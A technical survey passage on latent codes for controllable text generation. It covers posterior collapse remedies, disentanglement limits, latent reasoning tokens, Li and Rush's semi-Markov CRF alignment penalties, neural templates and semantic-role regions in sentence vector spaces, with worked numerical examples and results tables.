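The standard check is to measure the divergence on texts that were not used in training. For a Gaussian encoder with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ in dimension i, and a standard normal prior, it is

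KL = Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²), summed over all dimensions i.

A dimension that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every text contributes nothing and carries no information. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 contributes 1.25 nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Developers should check each dimension separately because some can collapse while others don't. When Shao and colleagues added the ordinary divergence term to their autoencoder, 71 of the 128 dimensions collapsed and fed pure noise to the language model trained on the codes. The model's score fell from 3.99 without the term to 3.48 with it (higher is better).

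*Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports another symptom, in which a sentence VAE trained without countermeasures produced nearly the same sentence from different sampled codes.

The divergence check doesn't work for a VQ-VAE. Its encoder picks one codebook entry for each text with certainty, so the divergence from a uniform prior over K entries is always log K, even if the encoder picks the same entry for every text. The developer should instead measure how many entries are used and how evenly. Because the divergence is constant, training doesn't push the encoder toward the prior, and van den Oord and colleagues found that their image model kept using its code even with a powerful autoregressive decoder.

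### Keeping the code in use

**Annealing** multiplies the divergence by a weight that rises from zero to one during training. At first the encoder can store information without penalty, and by the time the full penalty applies, the decoder has learned to rely on the code. Bowman and colleagues combined this with word dropout, which hides some of the previous words from the decoder. On newspaper sentences, the code carried 2 nats per sentence, enough to distinguish about seven equally likely alternatives. The total loss was 101 nats, compared with 100 for a language model without a code, so the code did not improve prediction.

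If the weight stays close to zero, the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder. It reconstructs texts well, but codes between those of known texts may decode badly. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports this behavior at a constant weight of 0.001. Shao and colleagues found that 0.1 harmed reconstruction and chose 0.001 as their best setting, so a good weight for one model may be a bad one for another.

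**Free bits** set a minimum charge. Kingma and colleagues divide the code into groups of dimensions and replace the divergence of each group j by

max(λ, KLⱼ).

If λ is 0.5 and a group carries 0.3 nats, the objective still counts 0.5, so the encoder can add another 0.2 nats without increasing the penalty. Unlike annealing, this needs no schedule. Shao and colleagues applied a floor of 0.5 to every dimension, which prevented the collapse and raised the language model's score from 3.48 to 4.13. Randomly dropping input tokens and parts of the code during training raised it further, to 4.70. With a floor, however, a divergence close to λ is weak evidence that the decoder uses that part of the code, because the encoder can store useless information there without increasing the penalty.

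**Weaker decoders** rely more on the code. Bowman and colleagues hid all previous words from the decoder. The code then carried 15 nats and reduced the total loss from 135 to 125 nats per sentence, still far worse than the 100 of a normal language model. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) examines a less drastic design, in which the decoder produces all tokens in parallel and the code carries the dependence of each position on earlier ones.

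A developer can also give the encoder an extra task. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds a loss for predicting masked words, so that the code has to capture meaning while the decoder handles surface wording. Researchers are still studying collapse, and *λ-VAE* (2026) attempts to explain it formally and provide a new remedy. For a new text VAE, free bits are a sensible starting point because they set a target for each part of the code without weakening the decoder.

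### When the code does not match human concepts

A code can carry plenty of information and still be useless for rules. A code is disentangled if each dimension corresponds to one independent factor in the data, such as sentiment or formality. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that, without assumptions about the model and the data, no method can guarantee such a code from unlabeled data alone.

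A rotation shows why. Suppose that z₁ sets how positive a description is, z₂ sets how formal it is, and the prior makes them independent standard Gaussians. Define a new code

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

This rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard Gaussians. A new decoder that converts u back to z and then runs the old decoder generates every text with the same probability as before. But raising u₁ by 1 now raises both positivity and formality by 0.71. Because the training data contain only texts, more data cannot help us choose between the two codes.

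The theorem covers any prior whose density is a product over two or more dimensions. For these priors, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the code unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one. If the prior isn't Gaussian, one can build such a map by converting each dimension to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back.

Discrete codes have a similar problem. For example, a code might use two independent fair bits, one for whether the text is positive and one for whether it is formal. Replacing the second bit with one that records whether the original two are equal also gives a pair of independent fair bits. However, flipping the first bit while holding the new second bit fixed changes both sentiment and formality.

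The result doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data and networks have structure that may favor the right code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random seeds. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without labels. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree. The images were artificial or tightly controlled, with known factors, and there is little reason to expect text to be easier.

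A developer who wants to write rules over a latent code needs something that fixes the code's meaning. A modest number of labels may be enough for a single concept, as with the sentiment code of Hu and colleagues. Structure from outside the text, such as the table fields in Li and Rush's system, can also fix the meaning. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) separated semantic roles (such as who performs an action) in sentence vectors better with supervision than without it.

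A codebook learned without labels may match human categories only weakly. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) fitted eight symbols to the internal vectors of a video model and compared them with action categories. The relationship was statistically clear, but the symbols carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about the category, out of a possible 3.

### Latent tokens that decode into text

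Recent language models offer a practical test of learned codebooks. Many models write hundreds of tokens or more of reasoning before answering. Several groups have replaced some or all of this text with a few latent tokens.

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a VQ-VAE to encode every 16 tokens of reasoning as one of 1,024 codebook entries. They then trained language models on solutions whose reasoning began with these entries and continued in ordinary text. The traces became 17% shorter on average, and small Llama models scored about 4 percentage points higher on two mathematics benchmarks than when trained on full text. A decoder can turn the entries back into text, but it also receives the question. Each entry carries at most 10 bits, far too few to specify 16 tokens, so the decoder must fill in much of the wording itself.

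*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces all of the written reasoning with latent tokens. The method renders the reasoning as an image, compresses the image with a text-recognition model and maps the result to a codebook of 10,000 entries. A language model learns to generate these entries as if they were words, and a separate decoder learns to turn them back into text. With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the system averaged 62.9% on four sets of school arithmetic problems and used 5.4 latent tokens per problem. The same model trained to write out its reasoning averaged 79.2% with 105 tokens. On harder problems, the latent version scored higher than written reasoning for a model with 2 billion parameters (34.0% against 29.2%) but clearly lower for models with 4 and 8 billion.

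The model does use these tokens, since average accuracy fell by 12.4 percentage points when Chang and colleagues stopped the latent phase after four of them. The evidence that people can read the tokens is much weaker, because it consists of six decoded examples. The decoder changed meters to miles in one example and Eliza to Ethan in another, though neither error affects the arithmetic. In a problem about a tree that grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, the model correctly answers one year, but the decoded reasoning doesn't support that answer because it multiplies the $90 cost of planting by the price of a lemon.

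Fluent decoded text is also generally poor evidence that the encoder supplies much information. Liu points out that a language model attached to an encoder can write plausible descriptions from its own knowledge of language, even if the encoder supplies little.

The most systematic readability tests so far concern continuous latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI, two methods in which a small language model feeds its own hidden vectors back in as input instead of writing words. They first checked whether the models needed these vectors, and found that on two sets of logic puzzles, removing the latent phase entirely left nearly all answers unchanged. The models had learned to do without the code, as happens in posterior collapse in a VAE, though for a different reason.

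The vectors did matter on arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten words closest to each vector and searched the lists for the numbers in a known correct solution, in an order consistent with its steps. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model. They also developed a way to recover and check a reasoning trace without knowing the solution. It succeeded for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, where an explanation would be most useful.

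These arithmetic solutions are short chains of equations. In *KaVa* (2025), a related method, the vectors were easy to decode after training on equations but harder after training on longer reasoning in ordinary language. A continuous code can therefore be more readable than expected, at least when the training text is already close to symbolic.

To control generation, a developer also needs to know how changing the code affects the output. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether replacing one latent token with another produces a corresponding change in the decoded step and the answer, so a rule over these tokens may constrain the code without constraining the reasoning.

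## Training prior knowledge into discrete codes

Li and Rush use prior knowledge during training to fix the meaning of their control states, the labels that tie stretches of text to table fields. They rely on the observation that a sentence about a restaurant usually repeats the words in its table.

### A generator that writes labels and words

Their generator alternates between choosing a label and choosing a word. For a table d, a text x and a code z with one label per word,

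p(x, z | d) = product over t of p(zₜ | d, earlier words and labels) · p(xₜ | d, earlier words and labels, zₜ).

Each choice can depend on everything written so far, as in an ordinary autoregressive model. This dependence keeps the generator expressive but makes its exact posterior over labels infeasible to compute.

An encoder therefore supplies an approximate posterior q. Training requires three things from q: samples, its entropy, and the probability that a given stretch of text has a given label. Li and Rush chose a semi-Markov conditional random field (CRF), which allows exact computation of all three. A CRF gives every labeling a score and divides it by the total score of all labelings. The semi-Markov kind labels segments of one or more words, and the score of a labeling is a product with one term per segment:

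transition(previous label, label) · length(number of words) · emission(words, label).

The emission scores come from a recurrent network that reads the finished sentence in both directions. Every segment length up to eight words gets the same score, and longer segments are not allowed.

### Summing over every labeling

With nine labels, a 15-word sentence has about 9 × 10¹⁴ possible labelings. A dynamic program adds up their scores without listing them, because each term depends only on one segment and the label before it. Let Bᵢ(c) be the total score of all ways to label the words after position i, given that the segment ending at i has label c. The program starts at the end of the sentence, where B is 1, and works backward:

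Bᵢ(c) = sum over next labels c′ and lengths ℓ of transition(c, c′) · length(ℓ) · emission(next ℓ words, c′) · Bᵢ₊ℓ(c′).

For n words, K labels and segments of at most L words, the number of steps grows as K²nL. The 15-word example takes about 10,000 steps.

Take just the two words "coffee shop" and the labels "type" and "other". Set all transition and length scores to 1, and let the emission scores be:

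| Segment | type | other |
|---|---|---|
| coffee shop | 6 | 2 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 |
| shop | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After "coffee", the remaining total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. At the start, the two words can form one segment, which contributes 6 + 2 = 8, or two segments, which contribute (1 + 1) · 1 = 2. The total is 10, so the probability that "coffee shop" is a single segment with the label "type" is 6/10 = 0.6.

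Software can compute the probabilities of all segments at once by differentiating the logarithm of the total with respect to the logarithm of each segment's score. The same recursion finds the most probable labeling with maxima in place of sums, and another variant gives the entropy. To sample a labeling, the software picks the first segment with probability equal to its share of the total, then repeats this for the rest of the sentence.

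### Three penalties

Li and Rush first search the training sentence for exact copies of table values. In "Clowns is a coffee shop near Clare Hall", this aligns "coffee shop" with the field "type". They then use three penalties to compare the alignments with q.

| Penalty | Applies to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Each span that copies a field's value | 1 − probability that the span has that field's label |
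| Exclusion | Each span that doesn't copy the value of a field in the table | Probability that the span has that field's label |
| Coverage | Each field | Difference between the expected number of segments with its label and 1, or 0 if the table lacks the field |

In the two-word example, the inclusion penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. "Coffee" and "shop" each have a probability of 0.1 of being a separate segment with the label "type", so the exclusion penalty is 0.2. The expected number of "type" segments is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, which makes the coverage penalty 0.2. The total penalty R is 0.8.

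Training maximizes

objective = ELBO − λR,

where λ sets the strength of the penalties. Here the ELBO equals the average of log p(x, z | d) over codes drawn from q, plus the entropy of q.

Suppose that the generator's own posterior also gives "coffee shop" the label "type" with probability 0.6 and agrees with q on everything else. The bound is then as high as it can be for this generator. If the encoder raises the emission score of "coffee shop" as "type" from 6 to 36, the probability of that label rises to 0.9:

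| Quantity | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion penalty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Exclusion penalty | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Coverage penalty | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Total penalty R | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loss in the ELBO | 0 | 0.226 |

The ELBO falls by 0.226 because q now differs from the generator's posterior. With λ = 1, the objective still rises by 0.6 − 0.226 = 0.374, but with λ = 0.1 it falls by 0.166. The best probability for this generator is 0.92 when λ is 1 and 0.65 when λ is 0.1.

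The penalties directly affect only the encoder. They affect the generator indirectly, because it learns to predict labels and words from codes sampled from the encoder's distribution q. As "coffee shop" is labeled "type" more often in these samples, the generator's own posterior shifts the same way and the loss in the ELBO shrinks.

### Training the two networks together

The dynamic program can't compute the average of log p(x, z | d), because the generator's probabilities depend on all earlier labels. Li and Rush estimate it by sampling several codes for each sentence and running the generator on each code. They update the encoder with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes samples more likely if they scored above the average of the others. The gradients are noisy. They also anneal the weight of the entropy and of the generator's label probabilities to prevent posterior collapse.

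Generating text requires only the generator. By default, beam search looks for a probable combination of labels and words. To control the text, a user fixes the labels, and beam search then chooses only the words.

### Results on restaurants and biographies

Li and Rush tested the method on two datasets. E2E contains about 50,000 restaurant descriptions, with eight table fields and a vocabulary of 945 words. WikiBio contains about 700,000 opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies, with roughly 6,000 field types. The main measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap between generated word sequences and human-written references from 0 to 100.

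| System on E2E | BLEU, validation | BLEU, test |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder without a code | 70.81 | 66.34 |
| Labels, no penalties | 69.10 | not reported |
| Labels fully imposed by word matching | 69.36 | not reported |
| Labels with soft penalties | 72.93 | 67.12 |

Adding labels with soft penalties improved the output over that of a plain model, while adding them without penalties or imposing them outright made it worse. However, this comparison uses the validation data, which developers normally also use to choose settings, and the paper reports only one score per system. On the test data, the gain over the plain model shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8, and a specialized system without learned labels scored higher, at 68.60. The results are stronger evidence that the labels did not reduce quality than that they raised it.

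On WikiBio, the method scored 44.7 BLEU, compared with 43.7 for a plain encoder-decoder and 44.9 for one designed around table fields.

Li and Rush also measured how well the labels matched the table. Precision is the share of words under a field's label that occur in that field's value. Recall is the share of words in the table that the text reproduces under the right labels. Coverage is the number of labeled field segments divided by the number of fields in the table.

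| System on E2E | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fully imposed | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| Soft penalties | 1.0 | 0.969 | 1.0 |

These figures leave out the yes-or-no field "family friendly", because the descriptions never express it by copying its value. On WikiBio, precision was 0.83.

The scores show that the labels track copied words very closely, as the penalties train them to do, but not that the statements are true. One printed WikiBio output describes its subject as "an associate professor of piano studies at miss america 1968". A sentence like this can score well on precision if the table contains the words. Coverage is a ratio of counts, so mentioning one field twice could make up for leaving out another.

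The models chose their own labels in this test. The evidence that a user can control the text is the eight printed sentences about Clowns. The paper does not report how often the text follows a label sequence chosen by a user.

There is better evidence that the generator uses the code. On E2E, the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the generator's predictions of the labels was 12.8 with penalties and 19.8 without them. A collapsed code would have a divergence of zero. The penalties barely changed how well the model predicted E2E text, with a per-word perplexity of 3.70 with them and 3.74 without. They made prediction slightly worse on WikiBio, where perplexity rose from 3.82 to 4.07.

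### Why soft penalties beat imposed labels

In the version with imposed labels, a program labels each word that matches a field's value with that field and gives every other word a generic label. The generator then learns from these labels as if they were correct. Li and Rush observed informally that this labeling often forced a wrong decision when two fields had the same value.

Suppose a table lists both the price and the customer rating as "high", and the sentence mentions "a high customer rating". Word matching doesn't show which field "high" describes, so a program that has to choose may well pick the price. With soft penalties, labeling "high" as price or as rating incurs the same total penalty, so the choice depends on the ELBO, which favors labels that help predict the words. Since the encoder reads the entire sentence, it can learn that "high" before "customer rating" belongs to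 the rating.

Paraphrases cause a similar problem. In an example from Li and Rush, the table lists "less than 10 dollars" and the text uses "cheap". The program with imposed labels marks "cheap" as generic, which trains the generator to treat the word as unrelated to price. Under the soft penalties, labeling "cheap" as the price adds an exclusion penalty of 1, because the word does not copy the value. Labeling it as generic adds a coverage penalty of 1, because the price then appears nowhere. The two penalties are equal, so they favor neither label, and the model has to find the connection without their help.

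Soft penalties therefore avoid some of the harm a crude rule can do, but they don't supply the missing knowledge. Li and Rush list paraphrase as the main limitation of their rules. This limitation matters to anyone who wants a code because string matching is too narrow, since the labels here also get their meaning from string matching.

### Neural templates

An earlier paper, *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2018), avoided the approximate posterior by using a tractable generator, a neural hidden semi-Markov model in which each hidden state produces a segment of up to four words. This model writes the text itself, unlike the hidden Markov models that guide a separate generator.

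The next state depends only on the current state and the table. In the basic version, a small recurrent network generates each segment without conditioning on the others. The backward recursion above then gives the exact probability of a sentence, with the generator's probabilities in place of the CRF's scores, so training needs neither an encoder nor sampling. A second version lets every word depend on all earlier words. The sum over states is still exact because the words are known during training and only the states are hidden. Exact summation is infeasible for Li and Rush's generator because it also depends on all earlier labels.

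Wiseman and colleagues impose prior knowledge as a hard constraint during training. They give zero probability to any segmentation that splits a table value or includes it in a longer segment. The table value "Clare Hall" must therefore be its own segment, but the model can assign it any state. This constraint is safer than imposing labels because it fixes only the segment boundaries, and they found that it led to more plausible segmentations.

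After training, the software finds the most probable state sequence for each training sentence and keeps the 100 most common ones as templates. A user can pick a template, and the model fills it in for a new table. For a restaurant called Travellers Rest Beefeater, different templates put the name or the location first and include different fields. A template fixes only the sequence of states, so it may require a value that the table lacks. This is apparently why one template produced "a restaurant providing riverside food" from a table that listed no type of food.

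Wiseman and colleagues tested whether states correspond to fields by computing each state's purity, the share of its words that come from its most common field. They included only states that mostly produce words from the table. Average purity was 81.7% on E2E and 37.5% on WikiBio, where 135 states had to cover about 1,700 field types. Letting words depend on earlier segments reduced these figures to 81.2% and 36.3%.

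The restrictions on the generator reduced quality. The basic version scored 55.17 BLEU on the E2E test set and the second version 59.80, compared with 67.12 for Li and Rush. On WikiBio, the scores were 34.2 and 34.8, about ten points below Li and Rush. The systems differ in other ways, so the independence assumptions may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests keeping the exact computation in the encoder, where simplifying assumptions don't limit what the generator can write.

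### Learning part of the rule

So far the developer has specified each rule completely, including which label belongs to which field. For a large table this becomes expensive, because the cost of the dynamic program grows with the square of the number of labels. Li and Rush therefore also tried learning the mapping. For each field, a small network outputs a probability for every label, and three different penalties shape the result:

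- Sparsity penalizes a field whose probability is spread over many labels.
- Fit penalizes disagreement between this mapping and the labels that the encoder gives to copied values.
- Diversity penalizes a sentence that uses only a few labels.

Without the diversity penalty, training could satisfy the other two by giving every field the same label. On WikiBio, the learned mapping scored 44.2 BLEU, compared with 44.7 for the fixed one. With the learned mapping, the developer doesn't have to assign labels by hand, but someone still has to inspect the result to find out what each label means.

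In their 2018 paper on learnable constraints, Hu and colleagues went further and learned the scoring function of the rule. Their constraint f gives each text a score. As with the logic rules of 2016, the generator learns to imitate a reweighted version q of its own distribution:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(αf(x)) / Z.

Here α is the strength of the constraint, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose the generator produces a good sentence 10% of the time and a poor one 90%. If f is 1 for the good sentence and 0 for the poor one, and α is 2, q gives the good sentence a probability of 45%.

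If f has parameters of its own, the obvious way to train them is to raise f on texts drawn from q. This fails when those texts are poor, because f learns to reward them. Hu and colleagues found a better method by noticing that the same equations appear in reinforcement learning, where f is the reward and q is the improved policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behavior. Applied here, it raises f on real texts and lowers it on texts from q:

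change in f's parameters ∝ average gradient of f over real texts − average gradient of f over texts from q.

The software estimates the second average by drawing texts from the generator and weighting each by exp(αf(x)).

In the text experiment, a model had to fill gaps in sentences from film reviews. The constraint was a second network that read the completed sentence and tried to recover the words originally in the gap. Only this task was specified, and the network learned its parameters jointly with the generator.

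| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Rated best by people |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30.30 | 19% |
| Network that separates real from generated text | 30.01 | 20% |
| Constraint trained on texts from q alone | 31.27 | 15% |
| Constraint trained by inverse reinforcement learning | 28.69 | 24% |

The improvement is small, but the obvious method did worse than using no constraint at all. Learning the constraint made a larger difference in an experiment on generating images of people in new poses. The constraint compared body parts in the generated and real images, using a network trained beforehand on other data. On 200 test cases, people preferred the model with a learned constraint 77% of the time, the model with the same constraint held fixed 12% of the time, and the unconstrained model 3% of the time.

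Neither experiment used a latent code, since the constraints applied to the finished output. The formula also allows f to depend on latent variables, so a developer could in principle learn a better alignment rule for Li and Rush's labels. But a rule that adapts to the data may no longer express the knowledge the developer started with.

### Easier training, weaker meanings

*Latent Template Induction with Gumbel-CRFs* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) later made the labels easier to train. It kept a generator much like that of Li and Rush but replaced REINFORCE. The method adds random noise to the log probability of each possible label and picks the label with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling. It computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of this choice, so the encoder gets a separate signal for every label instead of one score for the whole sequence. A training step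 took 0.48 seconds instead of 1.42 and needed one sample instead of five.

This system used no alignment penalties. It scored 65.83 BLEU on the E2E test set, compared with 60.41 for the same model trained with REINFORCE and 67.12 for Li and Rush. But REINFORCE did better on a paraphrasing task. The new method could also still collapse. The encoder output the same labels for every sentence if the entropy weight was too low, and nearly random labels if it was too high.

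Without penalties, the labels had inconsistent meanings. Fu and colleagues describe label 44 as always marking the restaurant's name, but in their printed examples it also covers the landmark Clare Hall and the number 5. One pair of consecutive labels produced both "is located" and "is a family friendly". The generated text also got facts wrong. For a family-friendly restaurant with a rating of 1 out of 5, all three printed descriptions called it unfriendly to children or families and gave a rating of 5. These are only a few examples, but they illustrate why a developer who needs rules over labels should not treat fluent output as evidence that the labels have stable meanings.

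Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022) also extended latent plans to longer documents in *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*. Their system generates sports reports of several paragraphs by alternating between choosing the next part of a plan and writing the text for it. It outperformed strong baselines on basketball and baseball data and worked with only a few hundred training examples.

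### Pretrained models

Li and Rush trained recurrent networks from scratch in their experiments. Pretrained language models soon handled the same kind of task without a latent code. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) kept GPT-2 fixed and trained a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, with 0.1% as many parameters as the model. On E2E and two other datasets, this performed about as well as training the entire model. Prefix-tuning gives users no labels to set, but it removed much of the reason to add a latent code to improve quality.

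Developers can also supply a plan directly. *Plan-then-Generate* (2021) gives the pretrained model BART the table and an explicit content plan, and supplements ordinary training with a reward for text that matches the plan. This requires a plan for every training example, whereas Li and Rush infer the labels. When simple matching can produce the plans, the supervised approach is easier to build, but it is prone to the same matching errors that hurt Li and Rush's imposed labels.

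*Language modeling via stochastic processes* (2022) combines a latent plan with a pretrained generator. An encoder maps each sentence of a document to a vector, and GPT-2 learns to write the document from the resulting sequence of vectors. The sequence is modeled as a Brownian bridge, a random process with a fixed start and end. This gives the vectors a structure over time, but they have no named values that a rule could refer to.

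Posterior regularization has taken several forms. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022) applies it to the output of an autoregressive model instead of a code. The target distribution gives zero probability to any text that fails a yes-or-no test, and an auxiliary network learns to guide each token toward that target. *Exploring External Knowledge for Accurate modeling of Visual and Language Problems* (2023) uses a penalty closer to that of Li and Rush. Its model infers a hidden label for each word, and a term weighted by λ pushes these labels toward parts of speech. This term acts on the generator's predictions of the labels, not on a posterior conditioned on the whole sentence.

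For large language models, the latent code can be text. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) treat a written chain of reasoning as the hidden variable between a question and its answer, and fine-tune the model to sample from the posterior over such chains. This infers the code but doesn't by itself add rules about what the code should contain.

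The closest test of the full idea on modern models is a system called STaPLe. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, used it on three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The latent code is a short written principle, such as "directness", that explains how to improve a draft answer. Each round of training has two stages:

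1. The model sees a good reference answer, proposes several principles and revises its draft according to each. The software keeps the revision closest to the reference, provided that it is closer than the draft was.
2. The model trains on the saved examples, so that it learns to state a principle and revise its draft without seeing the reference.

The first stage produces thousands of different principles, too many for people to review. Ramji and colleagues therefore restrict the posterior to a small set of representative principles. To do this, they group similar principles and replace each one with the most central member of its group. The standard method, which Ganchev and colleagues used, is to solve for a multiplier that enforces the constraint, but that requires too much computation for a large network.

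The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, after four rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on revisions only | With principles | With grouped principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.9% |

Most of the gain came from training on better answers, and the principles added another 1.6 to 2.8 points. Restricting the model to the grouped principles had little effect on quality, so a code short enough to read may be practical. But this constraint is much simpler than Li and Rush's penalties, because it limits which principles appear in the training data without tying a principle to particular words in the answer. The model also picks its own principle, so the results don't show how well a person could steer it by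 choosing one.

None of these studies trains span labels with a semi-Markov posterior and alignment penalties into a large pretrained model. The dynamic program is unlikely to be the obstacle. A standard implementation stores a score for every combination of position, segment length and pair of labels, which is only 64,800 numbers for a 100-word text with nine labels and segments of up to eight words. In *Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF*, Johnson, Goralski and colleagues (2026) avoided storing these scores for genetic sequences of more than 100,000 positions by computing them as needed. They consider the standard implementation manageable for ordinary text.

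Sampling would take more computation, since the generator has to process several labelings of every training sentence. The alignment rule would also need to recognize paraphrases. Li and Rush suggested using pretrained models to build better penalties, which could let the encoder learn that "cheap" describes a price under 10 dollars.

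## Encoding inference rules and semantic roles in sentence vectors

Each of Li and Rush's control states labels particular words. An inference rule is harder to represent this way because it relates whole sentences. Yingji Zhang (not the Zhang of Ctrl-G) and collaborators at the University of Manchester try to represent both semantic roles and inference rules with continuous vectors. They hope each role or rule occupies its own region of the vector space, so that moving a vector between regions changes the text predictably.

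### Semantic roles as regions

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in the event a sentence describes. In "animals require oxygen", "require" is the predicate, "animals" names what needs something, and "oxygen" names what they need. Zhang pairs each role with its content, such as (predicate, "require"), and proposes that each pair corresponds to a convex cone in the space of sentence vectors. A convex cone contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. A sentence's vector lies where the cones of its pairs overlap.

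This predicts what happens when a program edits the vectors. Interpolation moves in a straight line between two sentences:

z = (1 − k) · z₁ + k · z₂, with k rising from 0 to 1.

Interpolating between z₁ and z₂ gives both vectors non-negative weights. If both lie in the cone for "require", every point between them does too, so all the intermediate sentences should keep that verb. Adding two vectors from the cone also gives a vector in the cone. Subtraction gives one vector a negative weight, so the result may leave the cone.

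These edits also need a space in which nearby vectors decode to similar text. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) attributes this smoothness to the VAE's Gaussian prior. Zhang used Optimus, a VAE with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder, and trained it on short science explanations with their role labels.

| Edit | Starting sentences | One output |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, similar sentences | "a beach ball is a kind of container" and "an atom is a kind of particle" | "a magnet is a kind of object" |
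| Interpolation, different structures | A statement about where protons are found and an if-then sentence about atoms | "1 in 6000 is equal to 27 in 10 years" |
| Addition | "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" | "animals eat plants" |
| Subtraction | "water vapor is invisible" and "the water is warm" | "quartz is usually very small in size" |

The last two outputs come from the neighborhood of the resulting vector. Over all pairs of sentences with the same content in a role, addition preserved that content more often than subtraction did, as expected if the vectors form cones. But for some contents, addition preserved the content less than half the time. Zhang attributes this to the small number of sentences that share a role and its content. With exact cones and a faithful decoder, addition would preserve the content 100% of the time, so the cones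 are at best a rough description.

A discrete code may preserve more of the input words without producing a better sentence. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) compares Optimus with T5VQVAE, which uses a codebook entry for each token. Given the sum of a sentence about rabbits and one about December, T5VQVAE generated "december is a kind of animal that may be in a winter". Optimus generated "a animal can usually find something to eat", which makes more sense but doesn't mention December.

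### Moving a sentence from one region to another

To change one part of a sentence on purpose, Zhang uses a decision tree as a map of the space. To replace "causes" with "means", for example, the method works as follows:

1. Encode many sentences with each verb.
2. Train a decision tree to tell the two sets of vectors apart. Each branch tests one dimension, such as whether dimension 21 is at most −0.035.
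3. Find the shortest path in the tree from the region for "causes" to the region for "means".
4. Change the tested dimensions one at a time to follow that path, decoding the vector after each change.

The sequence started with "fire causes chemical change", later included "fire can cause harm to plants", and reached "fire means chemical change". The next step gave "waste means igneous metal". Of 100 sentences with "cause", 71 ended up with "mean". This figure counts only the verb, so a sentence whose subject was lost could still count as a success.

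The tree distinguished the two verbs with 87% accuracy, but distinguished if-then sentences from simple statements only 58% of the time. Zhang found that many regions overlap considerably, which limits how precisely any such method can edit a sentence.

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*, tried to separate the regions. An invertible network maps each sentence vector to a new vector and can map it back exactly. The autoencoder stays frozen. The network is trained to place each sentence near the center of the cluster for its role and content, using a Gaussian with variance 0.4 instead of the usual 1.

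| Measure | Optimus | Invertible network without labels | Invertible network with cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who or what acts, naive Bayes | 93.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| Identifying who or what acts, nearest neighbors | 97.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| Identifying the verb, nearest neighbors | 91.1% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| Smoothness of interpolation | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.282 |

The first three rows give the accuracy of simple classifiers that choose among four contents. Smoothness is the distance in meaning between the two end sentences divided by the total distance of the steps between them, averaged over 200 pairs. The autoencoder without the invertible network scored 0.259, so the network and its labels added only 0.023.

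The printed examples show a more useful difference. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", Optimus generated "humans eat plants for food", which drops "require", while all ten of the supervised network's intermediate sentences kept it. Developers need this behavior to hold one part of a sentence fixed while changing another. All of these tests used short science explanations, and Zhang leaves idioms and sentences with complex clauses to future work.

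### What counts as an inference rule

*Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from parts of a sentence to steps of reasoning. A rule here is a recurring mapping from premises to a conclusion.

| Type of inference | Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Differentiation | log(s/W), with variable s | 1/s |
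| Syllogistic | AA1, or "Barbara" | All apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits | All apples are fruits |
| Explanatory | Argument substitution | A scar on the knee is a kind of scar, and a scar is an acquired characteristic | A scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic |

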